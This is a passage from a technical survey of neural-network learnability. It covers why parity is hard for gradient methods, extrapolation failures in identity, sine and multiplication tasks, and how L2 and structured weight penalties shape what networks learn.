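The statistical-query framework, which Kearns introduced in the 1990s, extends this argument beyond gradients. It covers any algorithm that learns from averages over the data rather than individual examples. For each query, the algorithm chooses a function φ(x, y) of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of φ to within a tolerance τ. A gradient is a collection of such averages, up to a scaling factor.

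With a parity target, the average of φ is the sum of a constant that does not depend on S and the correlation between p_S and some function of x. The squares of these correlations, summed over all parities, total at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation larger than τ. For every other parity, the constant alone is a valid answer. When a query returns this answer, it rules out at most 1/τ² candidates.

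With τ = 1/1,000, roughly the accuracy a million examples give, each query rules out at most a million parities. An algorithm then needs about a thousand queries to rule out every wrong parity on 30 bits, and more than a trillion on 60 bits.

This bound is a theorem that relies on no unproven assumption about which problems are hard. It does not apply to Gaussian elimination, which combines the exact labels of individual examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can also avoid the bound in principle. Shoshani and Shamir cite constructions by Abbe and co-workers in which SGD learns any parity because the architecture and starting weights make the network carry out Gaussian elimination. For ordinary training, Furman and colleagues cite a proof that the hardness also holds for SGD when gradients have limited precision and batches are not too small.

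### Noisy parity and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Gaussian elimination fails when some labels are wrong, because it adds equations and their errors accumulate. *On Learning Parities with Dependent Noise* (2024) reports that the best known algorithm for a constant rate of wrong labels takes 2^O(n/log n) steps, only slightly better than trying every subset. Nobody knew of a polynomial-time algorithm even for an error rate of about log²(n)/n. The hardness of noisy parity is a conjecture, but cryptographers rely on it, and *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as a foundational assumption.

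Progress has come mainly in special cases. Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, studies equations that each contain only k of the n unknowns, with an error rate that falls as n grows. The known fast methods look for small sets of equations whose left-hand sides cancel, then use the labels alone to detect whether there is a hidden pattern. For k = 5 and an error rate of n^(−0.8), Bangachev's method needs slightly more than n^1.6 equations, compared with n^1.8 for the previous one. About 2n equations contain enough information to detect the pattern, but it is not known whether a fast algorithm exists for much of the range between 2n and n^1.6.

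In October 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a more famous hardness conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables n. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three literals each. The algorithms solve it in 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many lower bounds based on the hypothesis survive with slightly smaller exponents if an older, weaker hypothesis is true.

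The statistical-query bounds for parity do not depend on either hypothesis. The refutation's effect on noisy parity is less clear, but it does not directly give a faster algorithm. Each noisy equation contains about half of the n unknown bits, so a straightforward translation into 3-SAT needs on the order of n² variables, and the new algorithms would take longer to solve it than trying all 2ⁿ subsets.

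### One fixed parity

Neither the gradient-variance bound nor the statistical-query bound rules out learning one particular parity. With a single possible target, the variance bound is G², which allows any gradient. The statistical-query bound shows that every algorithm fails on some parity, but the hard parity may differ between algorithms. For example, an algorithm that always outputs the parity of all 30 bits is always correct when that parity is the target.

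In practice, ordinary networks have as much trouble learning the parity of all the bits as the parity of a random subset. Abbe and Boix-Adserà partly explained this in 2022 with a symmetry argument. If the starting weights treat all input positions alike, training is equally likely to succeed on any two subsets of the same size. With 30 input positions, there are 155 million subsets of size 15, so the argument about large families applies to each of them. It does not cover full parity, because only one subset contains all 30 positions.

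Shoshani and Shamir closed this gap for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, trained by gradient descent with added noise. The weights start from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and each step follows the exact gradient over all inputs, plus fresh Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation. The loss is minus the average product of the network's output and the parity, so it is 0 for a network that outputs zero and −1 for one that computes the parity exactly.

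With probability close to 1, they prove, the loss after T steps stays closer to zero than

exp(−|S|/18)

provided that |S| is large enough compared with the logarithms of the network's width, the number of inputs, the noise and T. For example, the theorem covers a network with 1,001 hidden units learning the parity of 1,000 bits, with σ = 0.001. After 200,000 steps at an ordinary learning rate, its loss is still within 10⁻²⁴ of zero.

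The proof examines the gradient for one hidden unit. A ReLU unit is active on some inputs and inactive on others, and the size of its gradient depends on how well this on/off pattern correlates with the parity. Averaged over random weights, the squared correlation is less than 6·exp(−|S|/4). The correlation is larger for a few special weights. For example, if all of the unit's weights are equal, its pattern is a majority vote, and its correlation with full parity can be as large as about 1/√|S|. Random starting weights are almost never close to these special weights, and the gradients elsewhere are so small that the added noise dominates and the weights move at random.

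The theorem explains why difficulty grows with the number of relevant bits. It does not explain why networks fail at 30 bits, because at that size its guarantee is meaningful for only a few training steps. The unusual loss and added noise keep the distribution of weights symmetrical, which the proof requires. Shoshani and Shamir also prove a version for squared loss, but only for a single ReLU unit.

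How well a network learns a fixed parity can depend on its setup. Abbe and Boix-Adserà showed that a network with a bump-shaped activation function and whole-number starting weights can partly learn parity. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits in a string, which it reads one at a time. Such a network only has to store whether the number of ones so far is odd.

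### A loss surface with no bad minima

The small XOR networks sometimes ended in local minima. In September 2026, Furman and colleagues showed that parity can be hard to learn even when local minima don't explain the difficulty. They studied tree tensor networks, in which each unit multiplies the outputs of the units below it and forms weighted sums of the products. If each unit computes XOR, a tree of n − 1 units computes the parity of n bits.

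For every target such a network can represent, they proved that a local minimum of the squared loss must be a perfect solution if its weights are the smallest that compute its function. From any imperfect point, whatever the size of its weights, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss first rising. They verified their main theorem about local minima by computer.

However, the path down may be almost flat. Furman and colleagues looked at the point where every entry of every unit is ½, which they describe as having learned parity "halfway". Within a small distance r of this point, the loss falls by at most

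C · r^(n/2 + 1)

where C does not depend on r. For 32 bits, the exponent is 17, so if the bound still applies at a distance of 0.1, even the best direction lowers the loss by no more than C × 10⁻¹⁷. Gradient descent could take an extremely long time to leave such a region. The proof describes the surface around one point and does not show that training usually passes near it.

### Transformers and sensitive functions

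The high sensitivity of parity on all the bits causes trouble for transformers because an attention layer computes a weighted average over positions in the input. If the layer spreads its attention evenly over n bits, changing one bit moves the average by an amount proportional to 1/n. Later layers must then turn this small difference into the opposite output.

They can do so with large weights or with layer normalisation, which magnifies small differences by dividing them by their spread. Both options magnify the effects of small errors in the weights. In 2024, Hahn and Rofin proved that transformers whose output is sensitive to many positions occupy isolated points in weight space, and that the problem gets worse as strings get longer. These solutions are sharp minima, where a slight change in the weights raises the loss steeply. Gradient descent is unlikely to find them, just as it is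 unlikely to find the narrow basin around the sawtooth solution.

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, address the same question by showing that less sensitive functions have flat solutions. They designed a transformer by hand for targets that are sums of ω parities, each on D bits. Its first attention layer averages the relevant bits, a small network turns each average into a parity, and a second attention layer adds the parities. The sharpness of this solution, measured as the total curvature of the loss, grows no faster than ωD³. This bound rises with D partly because the zigzag function that maps averages to parities gets steeper.

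They then derived an upper limit on the test error of any transformer that fits the data with weights no larger and a minimum no sharper than in their design. In their experiments, both measures were about a hundred times lower in trained transformers. For a sum of ten 2-bit parities on 20-bit inputs, the limit becomes informative at 8,192 examples if they estimate one of its terms from measurements. Without that measurement, it becomes informative at about two billion examples, roughly 2,000 times the number of possible inputs.

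An upper bound on the sharpness of one design does not rule out a flatter solution for parity, so the evidence that sensitive functions need sharp minima still comes from Hahn and Rofin. Lintilhac and Shaikh also assume that training finds a suitably flat solution, but do not show how gradient descent would reach it.

### Conditions that make parity learnable

Parity is much easier to learn when it depends on only a few bits. The table compares the typical size of the target-dependent part of the gradient, based on the bound above, for parities on any subset of the bits and for parities on exactly three bits.

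| Input bits | Parities on any subset | Signal at most | Parities on three bits | Signal at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | G/32 | 120 | G/11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | G/1,024 | 1,140 | G/34 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | G/32,768 | 4,060 | G/64 |
| 60 | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | G/1.07 billion | 34,220 | G/185 |

In 2022, Barak and co-workers found that several kinds of network learn k-bit parities in about n^O(k) steps. The loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. They showed that SGD makes steady progress during the flat period, rather than searching at random until it happens on the answer, but that this progress does not appear in the loss.

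This hidden progress comes from a small difference between the gradients for relevant and irrelevant bits. The gradient for a hidden unit's weight on bit i depends on the correlation between the unit's on/off pattern and p_S(x)·xᵢ. This product is a parity of k − 1 bits if i is in S, because the two copies of xᵢ cancel, and a parity of k + 1 bits otherwise. A majority-like pattern can have a correlation of about n^(−(k−1)/2) with the smaller parity and about n times less with the larger one. The weights on relevant bits therefore grow slightly faster, long before the network's answers improve.

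Detecting a correlation of that size above sampling noise takes about nᵏ⁻¹ examples. This matches the statistical-query lower bound that *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) cites for learning a k-bit parity even slightly better than chance.

Changing the input distribution can also provide a signal. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) make half of the training inputs uniformly random. In the other half, the k relevant bits are either all +1 or all −1, and the remaining bits are random. Since k is odd, the label in that half equals each of the relevant bits. Over the whole dataset, every relevant bit has a correlation of ½ with the label and every irrelevant bit has none, so the first gradient step picks out S.

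They prove that a network with one hidden layer learns the parity from these inputs, including on the uniformly random half. A linear classifier on fixed features cannot do this for every choice of S unless it has exponentially many features or exponentially large weights. The proof requires k to be at most about the tenth root of n, so even k = 3 requires n to be at least about 59,000, ignoring constants.

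The target itself may contain easier parts. Compare these two functions:

Parity alone: x₁x₂x₃

Staircase: x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

With uniform inputs, no single bit correlates with the first function. The second function correlates with x₁, so a network can learn that bit first. x₂ then becomes detectable through its combination with x₁, and learning that pair makes x₃ detectable. Such functions are called staircase functions, and Abbe and co-workers showed from 2021 onwards that gradient-based training can learn them step by step. They measure a target's difficulty by its leap, the largest number of new bits the network must learn at once. The leap is 1 for the staircase and k for a k-bit parity alone. They conjecture that learning takes about n² steps for leaps of 1 or 2, and about n to the power of the leap for larger ones.

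### Supervising the intermediate steps

Training can create such a staircase by giving feedback on partial results. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave networks k pictures, each showing a straight line that sloped up or down, and the label was the parity of the slopes. Training on this label alone became much slower as k grew and eventually made no progress within 20,000 steps. Networks also trained on the slope of each line needed only 2,500 steps.

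The same idea applies to chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The model can compute a k-bit parity by taking the parity of pairs of bits, then combining the results in pairs until one remains. Kim and Suzuki proved in 2025 that a one-layer transformer can learn the whole sequence of steps in a single gradient update, if training supplies the correct earlier steps each time.

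*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) extends this to reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own outputs. With a reward for each correct step, a single update is enough. If the model instead learns to imitate correct solutions while building on its own earlier steps, it learns one level at a time and needs log₂ k updates, or three for an 8-bit parity. A reward for the final answer alone is subject to the same gradient-variance bound as ordinary training, so writing out steps helps only if the feedback also covers them.

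This transformer has much of the solution built in. A preset mask restricts each step to the results of the previous one, and the activation function squares its input, which makes products of two bits directly available. The gradient then contains a signal that is proportional to 1/n for the two relevant bits and zero for the others, where n is the number of bits visible at that step. A standard model would also have to learn the order of the steps.

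Amani and colleagues tested a standard language model, Llama 3.2 1B, on a chain of parities. Given 16 input bits, the model had to write 16 pairs of bits. It could choose the first bit of each pair freely, but the second had to be the parity of the first, the corresponding input bit and the second bit of the previous pair. Random guesses get the entire sequence right once in 65,536 attempts, so a model that starts by guessing almost never receives a reward for a correct answer.

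The model first trained on 1,024 complete solutions and then with reinforcement learning. It learned the output format but not the rule. In a second method, the model was given most of a correct solution and had to produce only the end, where a guess succeeds half the time. As it improved, it was given less. With this method, it learned the whole task in under 700 training iterations. The training data contained every intermediate step in both cases, so the first method's failure shows that having the steps in the data is not always enough, and the model succeeded when it could practise a few steps at a time.

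### What a weight penalty can and cannot do

An L2 penalty adds the term λw to the gradient. This term depends only on the current weights, so it is the same for every parity and does not change the variance across targets. The bound G²/2ⁿ therefore holds for any λ. L1 penalties and weight decay do not depend on the labels either, so none of these methods can reveal S when the data gradient contains no usable information about it.

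On uniformly random inputs, a penalty instead moves the network towards a constant output of zero. If the network's output is uncorrelated with the parity, its squared loss is

½ + ½ E[f_w(x)²]

which is smallest when the output is zero everywhere. The data gradient and the penalty therefore favour the same useless answer. The situation is different on a finite training set that the network can memorise, where a penalty can affect which of the fitting functions it learns.

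A penalty can also help when the data do contain a signal. In Daniely and Malach's proof, the first training step uses a learning rate of 1 and an L2 penalty whose gradient equals the weights. The step therefore subtracts all the random starting weights and leaves only the contribution of the data. Because the inputs are uneven, that contribution is large on the relevant bits and close to zero on the rest for hidden units with suitable starting weights. Without the penalty, random weights on thousands of irrelevant bits would remain and add noise to each unit's output.

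## Identity, periodic functions and multiplication: right on the training range, wrong beyond it

Networks trained on long parities make no progress, but a small network can learn to copy numbers in its training range almost perfectly. Outside that range, the same network can be badly wrong, even though the function it has to learn, f(x) = x, is very simple.

### Copying a digit that was always zero

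The psychologist Gary Marcus published a test of this in 1998. The input is a five-digit binary number, and the correct output is the same number. The training data contain only even numbers, which end in 0, and the test uses odd numbers, which end in 1. Marcus reported that people usually copy the odd numbers without difficulty. Marcus (2018) argues in *Deep Learning* that networks generalise well only when the test data are similar to the training data.

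Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, ran the test on a network whose five inputs connect directly to its five outputs. Across 100 random initialisations, the network copied every even number but only 12% of the odd ones.

The update rule shows why. If the outputs are plain weighted sums, gradient descent changes the weight from input j to output i by

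Δwᵢⱼ = −η (yᵢ − tᵢ) xⱼ

where yᵢ is the network's output and tᵢ the correct value. The last input is 0 in every training example, so the weights leaving it never change. The last output should be 0 in every training example, so training brings its weights from the other four inputs to zero. When an odd number arrives, the last output therefore equals a single weight that still has its random starting value. "Copy the last digit" and "always output 0" fit the data equally well, and the network has no reason to prefer copying.

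A convolutional network uses the same small set of weights at every position, so what it learns at the first four positions also applies to the fifth. It can compute fewer functions than the fully connected network, but it copied every odd number correctly.

Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, found three other repairs:

- They swapped the codes, writing each digit 1 as the number 0 and each 0 as 1. The last input was then always active in training, so its weights could learn.
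- They required the weight matrix to be orthogonal, which means that its columns are at right angles and have length 1. Once the first four columns copy their digits, the fifth can only copy the fifth digit, up to a sign.
- They converted the five digits into one ordinary number and fitted a straight line.

They call the swapped codes a cheap hack because the trick fails if another digit is fixed at the opposite value. The straight line works for numbers of any size, but it avoids the original difficulty.

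Some readers dismissed Marcus's test because the data don't determine a unique answer, and Mitchell and Bowers partly agree. They imagine replacing the digits at each position with arbitrary symbols and shuffling the output positions, so that people could no longer guess what an unseen symbol should become. For a fully connected network, the original task is always like this scrambled version, because nothing in the network's structure links the fifth input to the fifth output.

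*Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) proves that when each symbol has its own input, a broad class of learning methods, including deep feedforward networks, cannot extend a rule about identical symbols to symbols missing from the training data. These methods can extend the rule partially when symbols share inputs.

### Copying numbers outside the training range

Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, tested whether networks could learn the identity function on ordinary numbers. For each activation function, they trained 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of eight units, on numbers between −5 and 5. They then tested the networks on every whole number from −1,000 to 1,000. A network that always answered 0 would have an average error of about 500.

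| Activation function | Average error | Share of the error from always answering 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 493.65 | 98.7% |
| Sigmoid | 493.15 | 98.6% |
| ReLU | 83.63 | 16.7% |
| PReLU (a ReLU with a learned slope for negative inputs) | 14.66 | 2.9% |
| None | below 0.0001 | 0.0% |

A tanh unit's output always lies between −1 and 1, so a tanh network's output is bounded however large the input. ReLU networks have no such limit and can represent the identity exactly, as max(0, x) − max(0, −x), but training only brought their slope close to 1 on the training range. An error of 16.7% corresponds to a slope that is wrong by about a sixth on average, which gives an error of about 0.3 at x = 2 and about 167 at x = 1,000.

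### Why ReLU networks become straight lines

A ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through, or off. Suppose that the network's input moves away from the origin in a direction v, so that x = tv with t increasing. A hidden unit with weights w and bias b then receives

t (w·v) + b

Once t is larger than |b|/|w·v|, this expression never changes sign, so the unit stays on or off. When all the units in a layer have stopped switching, their outputs are straight lines in t, and the same argument applies to the next layer. Far enough from the origin, the network's output therefore follows a straight line in every direction.

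For example, consider a network with four hidden units, fitted to x² between −2 and 2:

f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) + 2 max(0, x − 1) + 2 max(0, −x − 1)

It is exact at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and never off by more than 0.25 in between. Beyond x = 2 it has no more bends, so it continues along the line 3x − 2.

| x | x² | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 100 | 28 |
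| 100 | 10,000 | 298 |

More units improve the fit inside the range but hardly help outside it. The slope of x² at 2 is 4, so even a nearly perfect fit leaves the range with a slope of about 4 and reaches only about 36 at x = 10. Extra bends further out could follow the curve, but there are no training data there to determine where the bends should go.

By this argument alone, a network could follow the target well beyond its data before straightening. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that in practice networks straighten almost immediately. They fitted straight lines to the predictions of trained networks outside the training range, and the lines always explained more than 99% of the variation. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, whose weights hardly move during training, they proved that the slope approaches its final value at a rate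 of 1/t. Their networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root targets.

Xu and colleagues proved that such a wide network converges to the correct linear function everywhere, given enough examples that cover every direction from the origin. The error outside the training range was much larger when some inputs were always positive in training, or when one input stayed constant, as the last digit does in Marcus's example. The theorem assumes infinite width, so it does not conflict with the ReLU result of Trask and colleagues, whose layers had eight units.

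An activation function that resembles the target also helps. Two-layer networks with the activation z² extrapolated a quadratic target well, but four-layer networks did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. Graph neural networks did well on graphs larger than those in training when Xu and colleagues built the nonlinear steps of the task into the architecture or the inputs.

### Continuing a sine wave

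A sine wave repeats forever. As the input grows, a ReLU network's output eventually becomes a straight line, and a tanh network's output approaches a constant because each of its units settles at a fixed value. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proves both results for networks of any fixed depth and width. No choice of weights lets either network continue the wave indefinitely, so better training cannot solve the problem.

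Using the sine itself as the activation function makes the right answer representable but hard to find. Shifting a unit's input by 2π leaves its output unchanged, so the loss has infinitely many local minima. Ziyin and colleagues propose an activation that they call Snake:

x + (1/a) sin²(ax)

The number a sets the frequency, and a = 1 gives x + sin²(x). Its slope is 1 + sin(2ax), which is never negative, so the function never turns back down. Two units with opposite inputs cancel the straight part and leave a wave:

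Snake(z) + Snake(−z) = 2 sin²(z) = 1 − cos(2z)

With z = x/2 − π/4, the right-hand side is 1 − sin(x), so two Snake units can represent a sine wave exactly. Ziyin and colleagues prove more generally that a wide enough Snake network can approximate any well-behaved periodic function over the whole real line. Their proof shows that suitable weights exist, but the evidence that training finds them comes from experiments.

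In one of them, ReLU, tanh and Snake networks all fitted points from a sine wave, but only the Snake network continued the wave beyond the training range, with the right frequency and a slightly wrong amplitude. When the target was a slow wave plus a smaller, faster one, a network with the Snake parameter a set to 1 left out the fast wave as if it were noise, while a network with a = 16 appeared to learn it.

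They also trained networks on 25 readings of one person's body temperature over ten days. The ReLU and tanh networks predicted a temperature above 39°C twenty days later. The Snake network stayed within the normal range and put the daily low at about 4 a.m., although it had no readings from that time of day.

A bias towards cycles can also produce wrong predictions. The Snake network, trained on US share prices up to January 2020, forecast a long recession that would end around early 2022, but share prices reached record highs in 2021.

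### Multiplying two four-digit numbers

Transformers fail at long multiplication even on the training data. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. It had to write the answer without intermediate steps. It got about 1% of the answers entirely right, even on the training examples, though about 81% of individual digits were correct.

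Let a₀ and b₀ be the last digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the ones before them, and so on. The digits of the answer, starting from the last, come from three steps:

sₖ = sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10, and rₖ = ĉₖ/10 rounded down

Here cₖ is the digit, rₖ is the carry and ĉₖ is a running sum. For 12 × 34, the sums s₀, s₁ and s₂ are 8, 10 and 3. From right to left, the digits are 8, then 0 with a carry of 1, then 4, which gives 408. In a four-digit problem, the fourth digit from the end depends on ten digit products.

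The network quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the product, and later the third from the end, but it never learned the four in the middle. A transformer with 12 layers and eight heads failed in the same way. Bai and colleagues also cite a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters that reached 95% accuracy, so a large enough model may be able to learn the task.

The same small architecture reached 100% with a different training method, implicit chain-of-thought. The training examples first include the written working, which the experimenters gradually remove in stages until only the question and answer remain. Bai and colleagues found that each attention head in the successful network's first layer attended to one digit from each number and stored information about the pair at that position. The second layer retrieved the pairs needed for the next digit. A linear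 readout recovered ĉₖ much more accurately from this network's internal values than from the failed network's.

This led them to attach linear readouts to two attention heads in the second layer and add the readouts' squared error in predicting ĉₖ to the training loss. With this auxiliary objective, the two-layer network reached 99% without training on written working.

Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training gets stuck in a local optimum that lacks the connections between distant digits. Their fix, an auxiliary objective, is consistent with this, but it also supplies the correct running sum at every step, much like the intermediate feedback that makes parity learnable. It therefore does not show whether ordinary training fails because the digits are far apart or because the final answer gives too weak a signal about which products to combine. They acknowledge that the objective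 is specific to multiplication.

### Same or different

Deciding whether two things are the same is closely related to copying. A network has learned the general concept of sameness only if it succeeds on things it has never seen. Tong and Pehlevan (2025) study this task in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, using networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each input is a pair of symbols, each a random list of d numbers. Training uses only L different symbols, and every test uses new ones.

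They first give a hand-built network with four hidden units. For symbols z and z′, it computes

|Σ(zᵢ + zᵢ′)| − ρ |Σ(zᵢ − zᵢ′)|

and answers "same" if the result is positive. For identical symbols, the second term is zero and the answer is right. For different symbols, the answer is right with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, which is 94% for ρ = 10 and 99.4% for ρ = 100.

Whether training finds a similar solution depends on how far the network's internal representation moves from its random start. Tong and Pehlevan call this learning richness and control it with a scaling factor on the output and a matching learning rate. In rich training, the weights came to resemble the hand-built ones. An approximate formula gives an accuracy of about 97% on new symbols after training on five, whatever the value of d, and it agreed closely with their simulations. In "lazy" training, the weights barely move,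 and the number of symbols needed may grow as fast as d².

Richer training also helped on images. The networks compared random bit patterns, shapes made of five squares in any rotation, and photographs from unfamiliar categories. But the richest setting did worst on the photographs, possibly because the network overfitted.

Ordinary networks did worse in earlier experiments. *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019) reports that wider hidden layers did not help them recognise equal vectors, and that greater depth helped only a little. The inputs and training set-ups differ too much between the earlier and newer experiments to attribute the difference in results to richness alone, but the newer results show that ordinary networks can learn the concept.

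### What an L2 penalty does where there are no data

An L2 penalty also shrinks weights that the training data never affect. In Marcus's test, these are the weights from the last input, which the penalty shrinks to practically zero. The network then outputs 00010 for 00011 and gets every odd number wrong. Without the penalty, a lucky starting weight could sometimes produce the right answer. Mitchell and colleagues state that L2 penalties, dropout and a preference for flat minima do not help on this task, though they report no separate test of them.

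Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, work through a Boolean version. Each of four bits is −1 or +1. The target is x₂x₃ if x₁ = 1, and x₃x₄ if x₁ = −1. During training x₂ is always 1, so x₂x₃ and x₃ are indistinguishable. Three functions that fit the training data behave differently when x₂ = −1:

| Function | Output when x₂ = −1 | Half the mean squared error over all inputs |
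|---|---|---|
| The target | Correct | 0 |
| The fit with the fewest bits per product | Wrong whenever x₁ = 1 | ½ |
| The fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients | Always 0 | ¼ |

The fit with the smallest coefficients halves the error only because it predicts 0, which is midway between the two possible answers, so it gives no information about the new inputs. The calculation minimises the coefficients of products of bits, not a network's weights. In experiments, ordinary networks and transformers came close to the fit with the fewest bits per product. Abbe and colleagues suggest that a preference for short descriptions might do better, because the target applies the same rule to two pairs of bits, but they did not test this.

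The architecture of a ReLU network prevents it from extrapolating x² and the sine wave, because every function it can represent becomes a straight line far enough from zero. A penalty only changes which of these functions the network learns, so a stronger L2 penalty may change the slope of the line but cannot make it curve.

### Penalties that contain part of the rule

A penalty can help if it pulls the weights towards useful values instead of zero. Kopparti and Weyde (2020), in *Weight Priors for Learning Identity Relations*, trained networks to decide whether the two halves of a bit string are equal. They replaced the usual L2 penalty with

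λ Σ (wᵢ − dᵢ)²

where the values dᵢ describe a layer that compares the halves bit by bit. For each pair of corresponding bits, this layer has the two hidden units from Frankle and Carbin's XOR network, one of which is active whenever the bits differ. The next layer just has to detect whether any unit is active. Setting every dᵢ to zero gives back the ordinary L2 penalty.

Standard networks scored 55% on held-out strings when each half had three bits, 51% with ten and 50% with thirty. With the new penalty, accuracy was 100% at all three lengths, and an L1 version did equally well. A strength of λ = 3 or more reliably gave perfect results. The networks could also learn unrelated patterns in the same strings up to λ = 10, but accuracy began to fall at λ = 30. The three-bit task has only 16 examples, four of them for testing, so the results on longer strings are better evidence. The method also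 requires the designer to know most of the rule already, because they must specify which bits to compare.

Madsen and Johansen (2020), in *Neural Arithmetic Units*, assume less. Their units add, subtract or multiply selected inputs, and training has to find out which inputs to select. An exact solution needs weights of −1, 0 or 1, so the penalty on each weight is

min(|w|, 1 − |w|)

This penalty is zero at −1, 0 and 1 and highest at −½ and ½. It moves a weight of 0.9 towards 1, whereas an L2 or L1 penalty would pull it towards 0. Training also resets any weight outside the allowed range to the nearest limit after every step. *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021) explains that the penalty is phased in gradually so that it does not outweigh the main loss before the weights are near a solution.

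The multiplication unit outputs the product of the terms

wᵢxᵢ + 1 − wᵢ

A weight of 1 includes the input in the product, and a weight of 0 contributes a harmless factor of 1.

In the main test, a network received 100 numbers and had to sum two hidden groups of them, then add, subtract or multiply the two totals. The numbers lay between 1 and 2 in training and between 2 and 6 in testing. A run counted as a success only if its error was below that of a solution whose first-layer weights were all wrong by 0.00001. The table gives the success rate over 100 runs. The middle columns show the earlier units of Trask and colleagues, which use a formula for the weights, instead of a penalty, to encourage values of −1, 0 and 1. Their combined unit also has a gate that chooses between addition and multiplication.

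| Operation | Plain linear layers | Trask's separate units | Trask's combined unit | Madsen and Johansen's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100% | 100% | 14% | 100% |
| Subtraction | 7% | 100% | 14% | 100% |
| Multiplication | not tested | 31% | 0% | 98% |

Trask and colleagues reported almost no error for the combined unit on multiplication. Madsen and Johansen used many more starting points and a stricter criterion, and found that the gate settled on one operation almost at random.

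The subtraction result is good evidence that the penalty and the limits on the weights help, because without them Madsen and Johansen's addition unit is just a linear layer. For multiplication, the design of the unit also matters. Giving Trask's multiplication unit the same penalty and limits raised its success rate, but it still failed when the hidden layer was large. No unit learned to multiply when the training numbers were all between 1.1 and 1.2.

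A network can find an unintended solution even when training aims for the right kind of weights. In another experiment, an image network read handwritten digits and passed its outputs to a multiplication unit. For a 9, the image network could output 81 and the unit could use a weight of 0.1, since 0.1 × 81 + 1 − 0.1 = 9. The answer is correct, but neither part has learned its intended function. Madsen and Johansen added a further penalty on the image network's outputs to prevent this.

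A penalty that favours whole-number weights is also wrong for some targets. *The Domain Mixed Unit* (2025) describes the Neural Power Unit, which raises its inputs to powers given by its weights. The unit needs a weight of exactly 0.5 to compute a square root, but Madsen and Johansen's penalty is highest at that value. The unit uses a scaled L1 penalty instead.

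## What a penalty on the size of the weights prefers

Kopparti and Weyde built part of the rule into their penalties, as did Madsen and Johansen. An ordinary L2 penalty contains no information about the rule, but it still favours functions that can be computed with smaller weights. The representation cost of a function is the smallest L2 penalty at which a given architecture can compute it. If training finds the best possible weights, penalising the weights is equivalent to penalising each function by its representation cost.

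### An L2 penalty on weights is an L1 penalty on units

With a single input x, a hidden ReLU unit contributes a · max(0, wx + b) to the output. Multiplying w and b by a positive number and dividing a by the same number leaves this contribution unchanged. The function therefore depends on the product aw, while the penalty depends on a² + w². Since (|a| − |w|)² is never negative,

a² + w² ≥ 2|aw|

and the two sides are equal when |a| = |w|. For a product of 4, the pair (4, 1) costs 17 and the pair (2, 2) costs 8. Even a very weak penalty favours the balanced pair, since both compute the same function.

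With several inputs, w is a vector of length ‖w‖. Adding up all the hidden units, half the sum of squared weights is at least

Σ |aₖ| ‖wₖ‖

and rebalancing the units reaches this minimum. This sum is called the path norm. Each unit is charged in proportion to the size of its contribution, so an L2 penalty on the weights acts as an L1 penalty on the units, and some units drop out altogether. The thresholds b are not penalised here.

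The result is different if the input weights are fixed and only the output weights are trained. The penalty is then 16 for one unit with an output weight of 4, but only 4 for four copies of it with output weights of 1, so splitting a unit into several copies lowers the penalty. When both layers are trained, splitting a unit doesn't lower the penalty, which is 8 both for one unit whose input and output weights have a product of 4 and for four units with products of 1.

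### One input: the total change of slope

A function of one input bends once for each ReLU unit, and |aw| is the change of slope at that bend. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, prove that the representation cost, counted as half the sum of squares, is

max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

The integral is the total change of slope, with rises and falls both counted as positive. The second term matters for functions that hardly bend. For example, the identity has no bends, but the two ReLU units that compute it have a penalty of 2. Many later papers add an unpenalised linear unit, so straight lines have no penalty and only the integral remains.

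Joining neighbouring data points with straight lines gives a minimum-norm solution, meaning a fit with the smallest possible weights. For example, the four-unit network that matched x² at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 has slopes of −3, −1, 1 and 3, so its penalty is 6, and no exact fit to those five points has a smaller penalty. Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, proves that with an unpenalised linear unit, every minimum-norm solution continues beyond the data along the line through the last two points. For x², that is the same wrong line, 3x − 2.

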